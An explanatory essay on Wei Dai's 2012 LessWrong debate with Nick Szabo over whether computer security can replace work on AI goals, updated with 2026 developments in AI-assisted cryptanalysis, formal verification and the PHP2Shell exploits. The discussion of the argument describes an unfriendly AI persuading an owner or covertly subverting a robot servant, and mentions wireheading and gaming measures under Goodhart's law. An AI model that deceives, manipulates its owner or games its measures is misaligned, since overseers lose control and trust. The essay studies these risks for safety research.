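# Wei Dai's "Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?" (LessWrong, 2012)

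## The post and the claim it answers

*Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* is a short post by the cryptographer Wei Dai on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality whose members also discuss the future of artificial intelligence. Dai published it on 21 July 2012, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. He asks whether people who want advanced AI to turn out well should work on computer security instead of the goals of AI systems, and he answers no. He once thought the answer was yes, and wrote the post to explain why he changed his mind.

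Dai rejects a position held by Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar who, like Dai, designed a form of digital money years before Bitcoin. Szabo held that the only useful questions about the alleged dangers of AI are questions of computer security. The idea had some support at the time. Three weeks after the post, in *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, Dai listed seven things that critics wanted people to do instead of building a "Friendly" AI, starting with computer security.

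As that title suggests, Dai counted himself among the critics. In the comments under the July post, he granted that a human team would probably fail to build a Friendly AI in time and without unacceptable risk. He preferred indirect methods, and had argued that nobody should try to build one until they had raised their own intelligence above the human level by safer means. His "no" therefore means only that security work cannot replace the study of goals, and he was not urging anyone to start building a Friendly AI.

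### Friendly AI and security

In 2012, "Friendly AI" meant a very capable AI designed to have goals that are good for people. The term came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Singularity Institute, a small research non-profit. Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected what the mathematician I. J. Good had called an intelligence explosion. *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) describes this as a chain of events in which AI of roughly human ability leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than all of humanity. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge called the same transition the Singularity. In *The Technological Singularity* (2011), he thought it plausible that people would soon create, or become, creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. People could not expect to outwit or overpower an AI that capable, so what happened to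 them would depend on its goals. An AI whose goals are not good for people is an Unfriendly AI, even if it hates no one. The standard example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which has no reason to spare the materials people depend on. Researchers now discuss most of these questions under the name AI alignment.

Security means keeping a system to its intended rules when an intelligent opponent tries to break them. This is harder than ordinary reliability because the opponent searches for weaknesses. A security engineer limits what a program can do, whatever its goals. A designer of Friendly AI works on the goals themselves, because a sufficiently capable program may find a way around any limit.

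Researchers could pursue both security and Friendliness. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, a draft chapter from the same circle, lists both progress on the confinement problem (how to stop a running program from passing information to places it should not reach) and a cognitive science of human values as things AI safety might require. Szabo, by contrast, wanted to keep the security work and drop the work on Friendliness.

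### Szabo's argument

Dai opens his post by quoting a paragraph from a comment Szabo left on his own blog, Unenumerated, under a January 2011 post attacking the idea of the Singularity. Earlier in that discussion, Szabo cites an essay by Timothy B. Lee on brain emulation. Judging by the link in *Around the Web* (2011), the essay came out on 13 January 2011, so the comment dates from that day or later.

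The quoted paragraph is Szabo's conclusion, and he gave most of his reasoning just above it. Another commenter had worried that machines would replace people, as they had replaced horses, once they could do people's work more cheaply. Szabo replied roughly as follows.

1. A program made for one task beats a general program at that task. Enormous numbers of narrow programs will therefore take over intellectual work, and a general AI will never be competitive.
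2. When machines can do nearly everything of value, people can live off the machines they own, as an heir lives off a trust fund. Those who own too little can earn their way in by doing jobs where customers want a human being, such as sport or manicures. Horses had no such option because they owned nothing.
3. All of this depends on ownership continuing to work, which means that people must stay in control of their machines.
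4. Owners already lose control of some machines because of poor security.
5. Security, and above all the security of property rights, is therefore the real issue.

Szabo does not define "secure property rights" in the comment. From the context, he means that owners keep control of their machines and assets no matter how capable other agents become. This requires more than legal title, since a court may confirm that a hijacked server belongs to its owner while the hijacker continues to run it.

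Szabo's standard for security is symmetric-key cryptography, in which two parties encrypt their messages with one shared secret key. It rests on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to invert. If such functions exist, no computer can break the encryption, however clever its software. Some researchers Szabo knew believed in virus-safe computing, the design of systems in which a malicious program can do little harm even when it runs. If they could make it as strong as symmetric-key cryptography, he reasons, it would not matter how smart a program was or what goals it had. He counts security of property among "the only real issues here" and says "the rest is BS".

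The word "useful" also reflects an argument about evidence, which Szabo developed in the week before Dai's post, in a LessWrong discussion titled *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams* (2012). He used "Pascal's scam" to mean a call to worry about a very unlikely outcome with enormous stakes, where the low probability reflects thin evidence and not known odds. He contrasted this with defence against asteroids, where astronomers can calculate the odds from orbits, engineers can simulate a deflection and if necessary test one, and further observation improves the estimate. Szabo thought that scenarios about general AI failed these tests but that the hazards of specialised software passed them, because people had been living with those hazards for decades and could build general theories, including theories of security, from the experience.

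On this view, a security question can be useful even when the prospects are poor. When Dai asked how much hope there was that protection against malware could be as strong as encryption, Szabo declined to give a probability but said the aim was clear enough for people to gather evidence for and against it. He called "goals" and "friendliness" hopelessly vague by contrast.

Dai answered the charge of vagueness with an example from his own field, cryptography. Cryptographers have several competing formal definitions of "secure", and a scheme can satisfy one of them and still leak its secrets in a way the designer did not foresee. This was so after decades of work by hundreds of specialists, while the study of AI goals had barely begun. Dai asked why "hopelessly vague" was a fair description of AI goals in 2012 but not of cryptographic security in 1980. It is a good question, and nobody in the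 thread answered it directly. Szabo offers no way to tell whether an idea is vague because it has no content or because it is new.

### Specialised and general software

Szabo had two reasons for expecting narrow programs to win. One was economic. Since Adam Smith, economists have observed that people and firms produce more when they specialise, and Szabo expected the same of machines.

Szabo's other argument was computational. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that can learn to act well in any computable environment. No computer can run AIXI itself. Hutter's time-limited version searches through all programs up to a fixed length, and every additional bit of length doubles the number of candidates. Someone who already knows something about a particular environment can skip almost all of that search. Szabo concluded that a general AI needs exponentially more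 computation than narrow programs, and so would lose any contest with them, in the market or in war.

Critics at the time cited human beings as a counterexample. One commenter in the *Beware Pascal's Scams* discussion called the human economy an existence proof, because people are general problem-solvers who together invented and now direct every specialised program. The commenter argued that software that reproduced whatever people contribute would be a general program with a competitive advantage. Szabo had already answered a similar objection on his blog by denying that people are general. He described a human being as a bundle of special-purpose techniques, partly inherited and partly learned.

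Szabo was very confident in his claim. When Dai asked him how likely it was that someone would create a general AI before specialised algorithms had filled all its economic niches, he replied that there was not enough evidence to distinguish the chance from "an arbitrarily low probability".

The general-purpose models of 2026 have shown that he was wrong about this. A single model writes software, proves theorems, translates, drafts contracts and looks for security flaws, and its developer sells it to customers in all those trades. In translation and many other kinds of language work, general models have displaced special-purpose programs. The calculation about AIXI was sound, but it concerned a learner that starts with no knowledge and must be ready for any environment. Developers train today's models on a vast store of human writing, which largely records what specialists have already found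 out. Human tasks also have much in common, so training on one often improves performance on others.

Szabo's prediction is partly right. A dedicated chess program still beats a general model at chess, and general models work better when they can use calculators, compilers and proof checkers. But the general model then selects the tool and controls what is done with the result, a job Szabo had reserved for people. A large model may itself be a bundle of special-purpose techniques, but that would not make the rest of his prediction right, because the model still competes across the whole economy as one product, and he had said no such product could.

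Szabo's conclusion about the value of security does not depend on this premise, so someone who expected a superintelligence next year could still accept it. His comparison with encryption applies to both narrow and general attackers, because a cipher that no computer can break is secure against either. Ownership depends on control of machines in both cases, and owners have more to fear from losing that control in a world with capable general AI.

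Szabo's "only" is harder to defend. If general AI never arrives, there are no general agents with goals of their own, and studying their goals can look like a waste of time. Once such systems exist, Szabo can dismiss the question of goals only if security can be made as strong as encryption and "secure" can be defined without reference to goals. Dai's two objections challenge these conditions. His post does not mention specialisation, which is one reason it holds up better today than the comment it answers. Szabo softened his claim in his reply, calling security one of the two most important things to study, along with law.

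### Dai's earlier belief in security work

Dai had himself felt the attraction of Szabo's view. Both men had majored in computer science at the University of Washington and were interested in economics as well as security. In 1998, Dai proposed a form of digital money called b-money. On his homepage, he describes it as a way for people using untraceable pseudonyms to pay one another and enforce contracts "without outside help". Property protected by cryptography, without courts or police, is close to what Szabo hoped for on a larger scale.

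Dai, though, began worrying about superintelligence early. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, a 2010 message to a mailing list he founded in 1998, he says his interest in the Singularity predates the list. One source was Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which researchers wake the Blight, a hostile superintelligence that seizes whole civilisations. Shortly after reading the book, Dai began work on Crypto++, a free library of cryptographic code for other programmers to use in their software. He believes it was the first general-purpose open-source cryptography library. In November 1995 he announced version 1.1 to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list of people who promoted cryptography as a defence of privacy and of freedom from government intrusion.

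Dai came to share those concerns, but a major reason he had taken up cryptography was to improve security against future entities like the Blight. He had thought security work was the best way to push the future towards a good Singularity rather than a bad one. The hope was reasonable for a cryptographer, because in cryptography a defender with an ordinary computer can hold off an attacker with vastly greater resources. If other kinds of security could be made as strong, people might keep what was theirs without having to understand or shape the minds around them.

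Dai gives two reasons for abandoning the idea of working on security instead of Friendliness. He came to think that in every field of security except cryptography, the economics favour the attacker so strongly that people could not hope to defend their property against smarter intelligences. He also concluded that nobody can solve security in a sufficiently general form without understanding goals, because an AI could take everything from an owner without breaking in, by persuading the owner to adopt its goals. He thought this made the problem essentially the same as Friendliness.

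## First argument: attack is cheaper than defence

Dai's first objection to Szabo is that attack usually takes fewer resources than defence. Both sides need time, money and skill, and security can protect people only if they have enough of these to defend themselves. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Dai assumes that cryptography is the only field of security, physical or digital, that favours the defender, and that the gap between attack and defence in the other fields will not close enough to protect people from smarter opponents.

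Dai makes the argument in one short paragraph and says only that the economics "seems" unfavourable. He adds that a Friendly AI could be seen as an offensive answer to the same problem, because it would take control instead of holding off attackers.

### Keys and flaws

A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender. AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The defender therefore does about 40% more work with the longer key, while an attacker who tries every key has 3.4 × 10^38 times as much to do.

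Most defences scale far less well. A bank that doubles the thickness of its vault door pays perhaps twice as much, and a burglar needs perhaps twice as long to drill through it.

Software is harder still to defend, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw that the defender missed. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and the defender finds each with probability 0.99, independently. The chance of finding them all is 0.99^100, or 37%. With 1,000 flaws, it falls to about 1 in 23,000. The attacker can be much less skilled than the defender and still get in. On average, the defender misses ten of the 1,000 flaws, and an attacker with only a one-in-ten chance of spotting each missed flaw gets in about 63% of the time.

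The same arithmetic suggests that a defender should design the system so that few flaws matter, or rule out a whole class of flaws at once, because looking harder for individual flaws improves security only slowly.

### What Szabo's claim about encryption assumes

Szabo's claim about encryption depended on one-way functions existing. Theorists have shown how to build secure symmetric encryption from any one-way function, but in 2012 nobody had proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle the P versus NP problem by showing that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

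Szabo was also too quick to extend the claim to quantum computers. Whether a function is one-way depends on the kind of computer trying to invert it. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, and in 2012 nobody knew a fast way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer, but Peter Shor had shown in 1994 that a large quantum computer could do it. So Szabo needed to assume that some functions are one-way even for quantum computers. Symmetric ciphers are less vulnerable, because the best general quantum search, Lov Grover's, would cut 2^128 guesses to roughly 2^64 steps, and doubling the key length would make up for that.

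Practical ciphers also lack a proof of security. Cryptographers trust AES because experts have attacked it for a quarter of a century without breaking it. One commenter under Dai's post pointed out that a better algorithm or a powerful enough computer could defeat a one-way function. A long enough key protects against the powerful computer, but the better algorithm is a more serious worry when the opponent is smarter than any human mathematician.

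In 2026, AI began to find such algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview helped to discover. One weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other improves on an earlier attack against a version of AES with fewer rounds. Neither threatens systems in use. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the HAWK attack recovers a key for a small test version of the scheme in under four hours on one 96-core server. The AES attack covers seven of the ten rounds and runs 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor. Even an 800-fold speedup is equivalent to shortening the key by fewer than ten bits, and the attack still requires the attacker to have an impractical number of chosen messages encrypted.

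On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards that the US standards agency NIST adopted to resist quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take many times more operations than the universe has atoms, and that three companion papers support the security of this kind of encryption.

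In a more worrying joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic report that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they urge a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Those standards replace public-key schemes, which let people who share no secret communicate securely, so the weaknesses are probably in public-key schemes and not in symmetric ciphers.

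Szabo's chosen example has survived, but public-key cryptography, which he had hoped would be as strong, has a worse record. Dai's one exception also needs a qualification, because a long key protects against computing power but not against new mathematics. Replacing a weak scheme does not protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded.

Even a perfect cipher has to run inside a program, which can have flaws of its own. Dai was struck that OpenSSH and OpenSSL, programs written for security, had contained design and coding flaws that exposed the systems running them. Less than two years after his post, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read the memory of web servers without breaking any cipher. Before its work on HAWK and AES, Anthropic had used the same model to find coding errors in several major cryptographic libraries.

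### Polaris and least authority

The virus-safe computing Szabo had in mind was Polaris, which a team at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories described in a 2004 technical report. On Windows XP, a program ran with all the authority of the user who started it. A spreadsheet program needed access to only one file, but the program, and any virus that took it over, could read, change or delete everything its user could.

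Polaris ran each program in a restricted account that could reach almost none of the user's files. When the user opened a document, Polaris copied it to a place the restricted account could reach, and later copied any changes back to the original. Choosing a file also gave the program permission to use it, so Polaris didn't need an extra prompt. A virus in a spreadsheet could ruin that spreadsheet but could not get at the user's other files, even if nobody had detected the virus or found the flaw it exploited. This design follows the principle of least authority, which gives each program only the access its present task needs.

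Dai thought it strange to cite a 2004 report in 2012, when malware still easily got past the defences of the latest operating systems. He was right about the malware, but Polaris never became a standard part of Windows, so malware's continued success is little evidence about whether the technique works. A better objection is that Polaris relied on Windows to keep the accounts apart, so a virus that exploited a flaw in Windows itself could escape.

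Mark S. Miller, who had worked on Polaris, later wrote a reply to this kind of pessimism with Peterson and Duettmann. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) argued that, with a few exceptions, engineers had known the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, and that the obstacle was adoption. Companies had built software worth trillions of dollars on foundations that nobody could secure, and few would start again from nothing. The paper proposed a "genetic takeover", in which a secure system grows inside the existing one, works alongside it and gradually replaces it, as personal computers had displaced mainframes. Cities similarly prepare for earthquakes by requiring owners to reinforce old buildings when they renovate.

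This changes the forecast, since adoption can become cheaper, but it does not refute Dai, because the cost of adoption is part of the economics of security. Peterson and colleagues were not especially hopeful. They listed several promising projects, including Capsicum and CHERI, which confine programs or parts of programs, but said none had achieved wide adoption. They also expected organisations to respond to a disaster by spending more on familiar methods that do not work, because an emergency is a bad time to try something new.

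Smartphones are a partial success for their approach. Apple and Google give each app its own storage and require the user's permission before it can use the camera or contacts. Smartphones spread alongside the personal computer before replacing it for many purposes. Commercial spyware such as Pegasus has still broken into phones through flaws in apps and operating systems.

Some engineers go further and isolate whole working environments. Qubes OS, a desktop operating system, lets a user put banking, email and work in separate virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. Roughly speaking, the user then needs only the hypervisor, the much smaller program that keeps the virtual machines apart, to be flawless, rather than the whole operating system. In the illustrative arithmetic, a defender who faces 10 flaws instead of 1,000 finds them all 90% of the time.

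The hypervisor still has to be correct, and researchers have found flaws in Xen, the one Qubes uses, that let a program escape from its virtual machine. The compartments must also exchange data with the outside world. A commenter under Dai's post noted that researchers trying to confine an AI would probably read its output through a terminal program, and that the common ones were written in C and C++, languages that make memory errors easy. Isolation leaves a small amount of software on which everything depends, and that software is the best candidate for a proof of correctness.

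### Proofs about software

Formal verification gives a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification. Dai does not mention it, although a team in Australia had finished the best-known example, the seL4 microkernel, three years before his post. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 435 lines of C per person-year. Hardly anyone could put that much work into verifying ordinary software, so in 2012 seL4 was as much evidence for Dai's view as against it.

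In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that AI would make proofs much cheaper. A language model may write nonsense, but a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

Ten months later, Anthropic and its partner Theorem tried this on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The proofs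 total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Comparing the new work with seL4 somewhat overstates what it achieved. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a full specification requires. Most of the new proofs show only that a program does not crash, and a program that never crashes can still give a file to the wrong person. The new proofs also apply only to code that the tests reach through their entry points, of which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239. OpenNET notes that the proofs do not cover problems with threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), code loaded while a program runs, or faulty hardware. It also describes a stronger result,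 a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method follows its published standard.

A proof about compiled code relies on a mathematical model of the processor and another of Linux, and either model could be wrong. Keles (2026) makes this point in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* and adds that well-known verified systems have had bugs. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification.

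Even so, these proofs count against Dai's claim that cryptography is the only exception. If the models are accurate and a program has no memory error on any permitted input, even a superintelligence cannot find one. Szabo wanted security that holds however smart the attacker is, and the proofs provide it within those limits. Dai called protection against malware as strong as symmetric encryption "quite hopeless", but it no longer looks hopeless for one important class of flaw in single programs of moderate size.

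### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A defender has to find a flaw, fix it and then get the fix installed. An emergency in October 2026 showed that AI helps more with some of these steps than with others. It involved PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites.

In early August 2026, the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to turn flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade into a way to take over servers. Researchers had found several of these bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. AI made the old bugs dangerous by making an attack practical. Attackers could have used it in the same way, but in this case the defenders did so first.

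Fixing the flaws was slower. Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, describes about ten weeks of secrecy, during which a working group changed around 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that AI helped to test the repairs. The secret came out just before the release, when identifiers for the flaws appeared on forums, Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack, and another company released software that already contained the fix. Any patch creates a similar danger, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

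The PHP team released the patches on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attack attempts had begun four days earlier and that mass activity followed soon after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Many operators took their sites offline as a precaution while they prepared to update. Whittaker judged nine days later that they had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

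The defender's old disadvantage is hardest to remove at the installation step. One team can fix PHP for everyone, but every server owner has to install the fix, so better research into finding flaws doesn't protect a server that nobody maintains. If an organisation has 100 servers and a 99% chance of updating each one in time, it has only a 37% chance of updating them all in time, the same figure as in the example of the 100 flaws.

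### Breaches and smarter attackers

The PHP case went fairly well for the defenders, but broader figures from the same month look worse. Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to security incidents, provide technology or sell insurance. Many reported 30% to 100% more data breaches in October than a year earlier or than in other periods of 2026, and the survey linked AI tools to the increase in hacking, according to *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* (Nan Boyi, 南博一, 2026).

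This is weak evidence about the balance between attack and defence. Sixteen companies are a small sample, and they see the attacks that succeeded, not those that defenders stopped. Nobody in the survey measured what either side spent. People were also looking harder for breaches, since the security firm Wiz, which Nan also cites, said requests to investigate possible breaches had tripled. Still, the figures fit what Dai would have expected, at least in the short run, because an attacker can use a better tool as soon as it appears, while defenders have to fix and update systems they already own.

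The long-run effect is harder to predict. Old code contains a finite number of flaws, and attackers cannot use a flaw that defenders have fixed everywhere. AI could therefore help remove them all, provided that people do not add new flaws as fast as they remove old ones. AI also writes much new code, and whether that code comes with proofs may matter more than how quickly anyone can search it for bugs.

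Dai's argument also covers physical security, where there has been no comparable advance. A verified program does not stop anyone from stealing the computer it runs on or tricking its owner into giving away the password. A smarter opponent would attack whatever the proofs don't cover. Dai's "every field except cryptography" is now too strong, but his conclusion holds as long as attackers have one practical way in, and owners still leave them many.

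Dai compares people with smarter intelligences, but his paragraph leaves out that people may have equally smart AI systems working for them. If an AI is writing proofs, its owner does not have to trust it, because the proof checker catches its mistakes and would catch most attempts at deception. But an AI that decides what to prove, installs updates or watches a network needs access that any attacker would want, and its owner has to trust it to use that access in the owner's interest.

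## Second argument: full security requires an account of goals

Dai's second objection would apply even if engineers had proved every program correct and every lock unpickable, because an AI can take what people own without breaking into anything. He illustrates this with two imagined cases.

In one example, Dai lives in an impregnable fortress. An Unfriendly AI sends him an extremely convincing but wrong philosophical argument, and he abandons his own goals and adopts the AI's. The walls are intact and he still owns everything inside them, but he uses it all for the AI's purposes. In the other, the AI does the same to one of his robot servants, which subtly begins to work for the AI while thinking that it still works for him.

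Dai asks whether he has kept his property rights in the fortress, and how anyone could define a "subverted" person or machine without mentioning goals. A subverted person or machine serves an attacker's ends while seeming to serve its own or its owner's.

Szabo wanted owners to stay in control of their machines. The robot's owner has lost control of it, so Szabo would have to call this a security failure. But the fortress owner's machines still obey his orders, so by Szabo's standard his security has not failed.

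### From subversion to Friendliness

Dai's argument takes only a few sentences. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Full security includes protection against subversion, for owners as well as their machines.
2. To say what counts as subversion, one has to say what the victim's goals were and which changes to them are illegitimate.
3. An exact definition of full security therefore needs an account of goals.
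4. Anyone with an account good enough for this would have most of what they need to build a Friendly AI.
5. Solving security in full is therefore about as hard as solving Friendliness.

Szabo could reject step 1 by saying that property rights protect control, and that an owner who changes his mind is exercising those rights. This is consistent, but he could then no longer dismiss everything outside security as "BS", because the fortress owner had as much reason to fear the argument as to fear burglars.

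Step 2 depends on the word "wrong". A person who changes goals because of a good argument has learned something and has not been attacked. A defender therefore has to distinguish good arguments about values from bad ones that seem just as good. Blocking every argument would protect the owner's goals, but it would also prevent him from learning from other people.

Step 4 is the weakest. A computer can detect a change to a file without understanding the contents, by comparing a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, with one it computed earlier. An owner could check a robot's program for tampering in the same way, which would protect the robot's goals without any theory of them. But a robot that learns keeps changing its own data, and the hash cannot show which changes are harmless. The method also assumes that the robot served its owner to begin with. Building such a robot is a version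 of the Friendliness problem, though a smaller one because the robot has one owner, while a Friendly AI has to be good for many people who want different things.

Dai calls the two problems "essentially equivalent" in his heading, but ends by saying only that they are "not very different". His argument better supports the second, weaker claim.

Dai's claim concerns only security that is general enough to cover subversion, so it allows that a great deal of security work needs no theory of goals. A cipher is secure if someone without the key can learn nothing useful from the encrypted message. An operating system confines a program if the program cannot open files outside its own folder. The engineer doesn't have to know what anyone wants in either case.

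Dai claims that the definition of security has to mention goals, which is true for security against subversion but not for the security of ciphers. One commenter thought the argument followed a pattern that could prove almost anything: to understand one subject you must understand whatever it interacts with, so you should study something else. That objection would be fair if Dai had said only that goals affect security.

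### Postconditions and utility functions

Szabo replied that people can usefully study a computer's "goals" only in actual algorithms or mathematically defined classes of algorithms. He suggested that the nearest thing in software engineering was the postcondition, a condition that a program's output must meet. He imagined a world where computers always check postconditions and other software ignores the output of any program that violates one.

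For a program that sorts a list, the postcondition might be that the output is in ascending order. This is precise and easy to check, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, so the programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Sorting is simple enough that these two conditions suffice. The owner of the robot servant would need a condition such as "nothing the robot did today served somebody else's interests", and nobody knows how to write that as a test. Szabo's remedy also works better for data than for actions, because other programs can ignore a bad list, but ignoring the robot doesn't help once it has opened the gate.

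Dai repeated his point that cryptographers, too, had worked for decades with imperfect definitions. He added that researchers were already trying to design algorithms with goals, including practical approximations to AIXI. He defined an AI as having real-world goals if it tries to model its environment, generally succeeds, and chooses actions by their predicted effects on that environment. This definition is clear enough to separate a chess program from a household robot, but it gives no way to find out which goals an AI has.

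Another commenter thought the utility function already answered the charge of vagueness. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent that has one picks the action with the highest expected number. Vaniver, also a commenter, found the idea somewhat vague because it didn't specify what the outcomes were. The function could apply to the agent's sensory inputs, its internal model of the world, or the world itself.

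The choice matters because an agent that values only its inputs can satisfy itself by tampering with them. If a machine's goal is a high reading on its paperclip counter, the easiest plan may be to rewire the counter, which researchers call wireheading. One critic argued that an agent's goals could never be about the world, because an agent can calculate only with its inputs and internal state. Dai replied that an agent can prefer one action to another because of its predicted effects on the world, even if the agent will never observe the difference. People do this when they provide for their children in a will.

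Dai also suggested treating "external reality" as the collection of all universes the agent might be in, an idea from his own work on decision theory. A more sympathetic commenter answered that the formal versions worked only in toy examples. He thought the definitions were hopelessly vague for building a Friendly AI, though not in general. Dai then made the weaker claim that the best approach gave "fairly clear" guidance.

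Szabo's critics therefore did not show that anyone could define an AI's goals exactly. But if full security depends on goals, and goals are hopelessly vague, then full security is hopelessly vague too. Szabo would have to give up either his claim that goals are hopelessly vague or his hope of security against every kind of attack.

Another commenter objected that the argument matters only to some people. Someone who is content to value whatever they value tomorrow can concentrate on security and ignore goals. Someone who believes in a single true set of values cares about goals only as a way of putting those values into practice. The commenter argued that protecting values from change matters only to people who think their values can change and who prefer their present values to their later ones. Many people seem to want to keep their options open, which would explain why property rights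 look so important to them.

This explains well why Szabo's position attracts people, but Dai's argument doesn't need the preference for present values. People who welcome changes of mind can still object to an adversary choosing those changes, and may object more than most, since a sufficiently persuasive argument could eliminate all the options they wanted to keep. The robot servant is a problem for everybody, because in that case the owner's values never change.

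### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is an ambitious later attempt to get safety from proof. Its proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

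One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires the machine to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The verifier checks that the risk from each order stays below a set limit. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most 1 in 10,000 at each step, a plan proved safe for 1,000 steps will be safe in reality with probability at least about 90%.

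Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write rules by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally. At level 7, the specification covers everything that humans might want, in all contexts. A cipher or a login system needs only the lower levels. A level 7 specification would give designers of Friendly AI as complete an account of human goals as they could need.

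The difficulty appears well below level 7. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The designers could forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also replace harm with something measurable, but a capable AI might then find actions that score well on the measure and still do harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The designers also cannot learn the specification from human behaviour alone, because different sets of preferences can fit the same behaviour even with unlimited data.

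A specification can define which outcomes are acceptable without defining which is best, which is an advantage over a full account of goals. Dalrymple and colleagues require that an AI be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing. This counts against a strict equivalence between security and Friendliness, because a list of forbidden outcomes could be much shorter than a list of everything people value.

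Dai's fortress is hard to fit into this scheme. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model need not predict what people will do. It can allow each person a range of behaviour, and the verifier can check that the system is safe across that range. But if the model allows the owner to do anything, it cannot show whether he gave away the fortress freely or because an AI talked him into it. The designers would have to either forbid him from ever giving the fortress away or model how people respond to arguments.

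### Dai's exchange with Omohundro

Dai raised the problem himself in August 2024, in a comment on *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a summary of a discussion between Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors. They hoped AI would soon replace the world's insecure software and hardware with versions that came with proofs, and they wanted to formalise social mechanisms such as money, contracts and voting.

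In his 2012 post, Dai asked whether anyone could formalise desirable properties of social systems with the existing understanding of human values. He thought not, and he expected philosophical progress to be too slow to help in time. His experience with provable security in cryptography also made him sceptical of proofs, though he noted that it was more than ten years old.

Omohundro agreed that the philosophical questions were important but wanted to leave them for later. He argued that banks, voting systems and communications would soon face attacks by AI, and that their defences would probably fail unless someone had proved the rules behind them robust. For the longer term, he suggested formalising mechanisms that let people make their own choices, such as prediction markets and quadratic voting, in which each additional vote on an issue costs more than the last.

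Dai answered that proving a voting system works as designed was much less ambitious than achieving safety from superhuman AI. Such a proof would not stop an AI from designing a biological weapon or persuading the voters. He could not see how the plan was an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro replied that the modest goal was only for the first stage, and that he would welcome a pause if one were possible. He described a possible end state in which people have total freedom as long as they do not harm other people or the infrastructure. But whoever writes the specification for that world still has to settle what people's interests are, because the condition depends on what counts as harm.

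Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, doubted that even narrower specifications would work. He supported formal verification as one method among several, but argued that safety depends on the whole social and technical setting. As an exercise, he asked readers to specify a biology lab that blocks dangerous outcomes without blocking valuable research.

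He also offered a bet on one of the proposed projects, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. He staked $10,000 against $1,000 from one of the paper's authors. The author would win if there were a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and the lock then survived expert attempts to pick it in 2027. About six months later, the author put his chances of winning below 10% because no relevant project had started.

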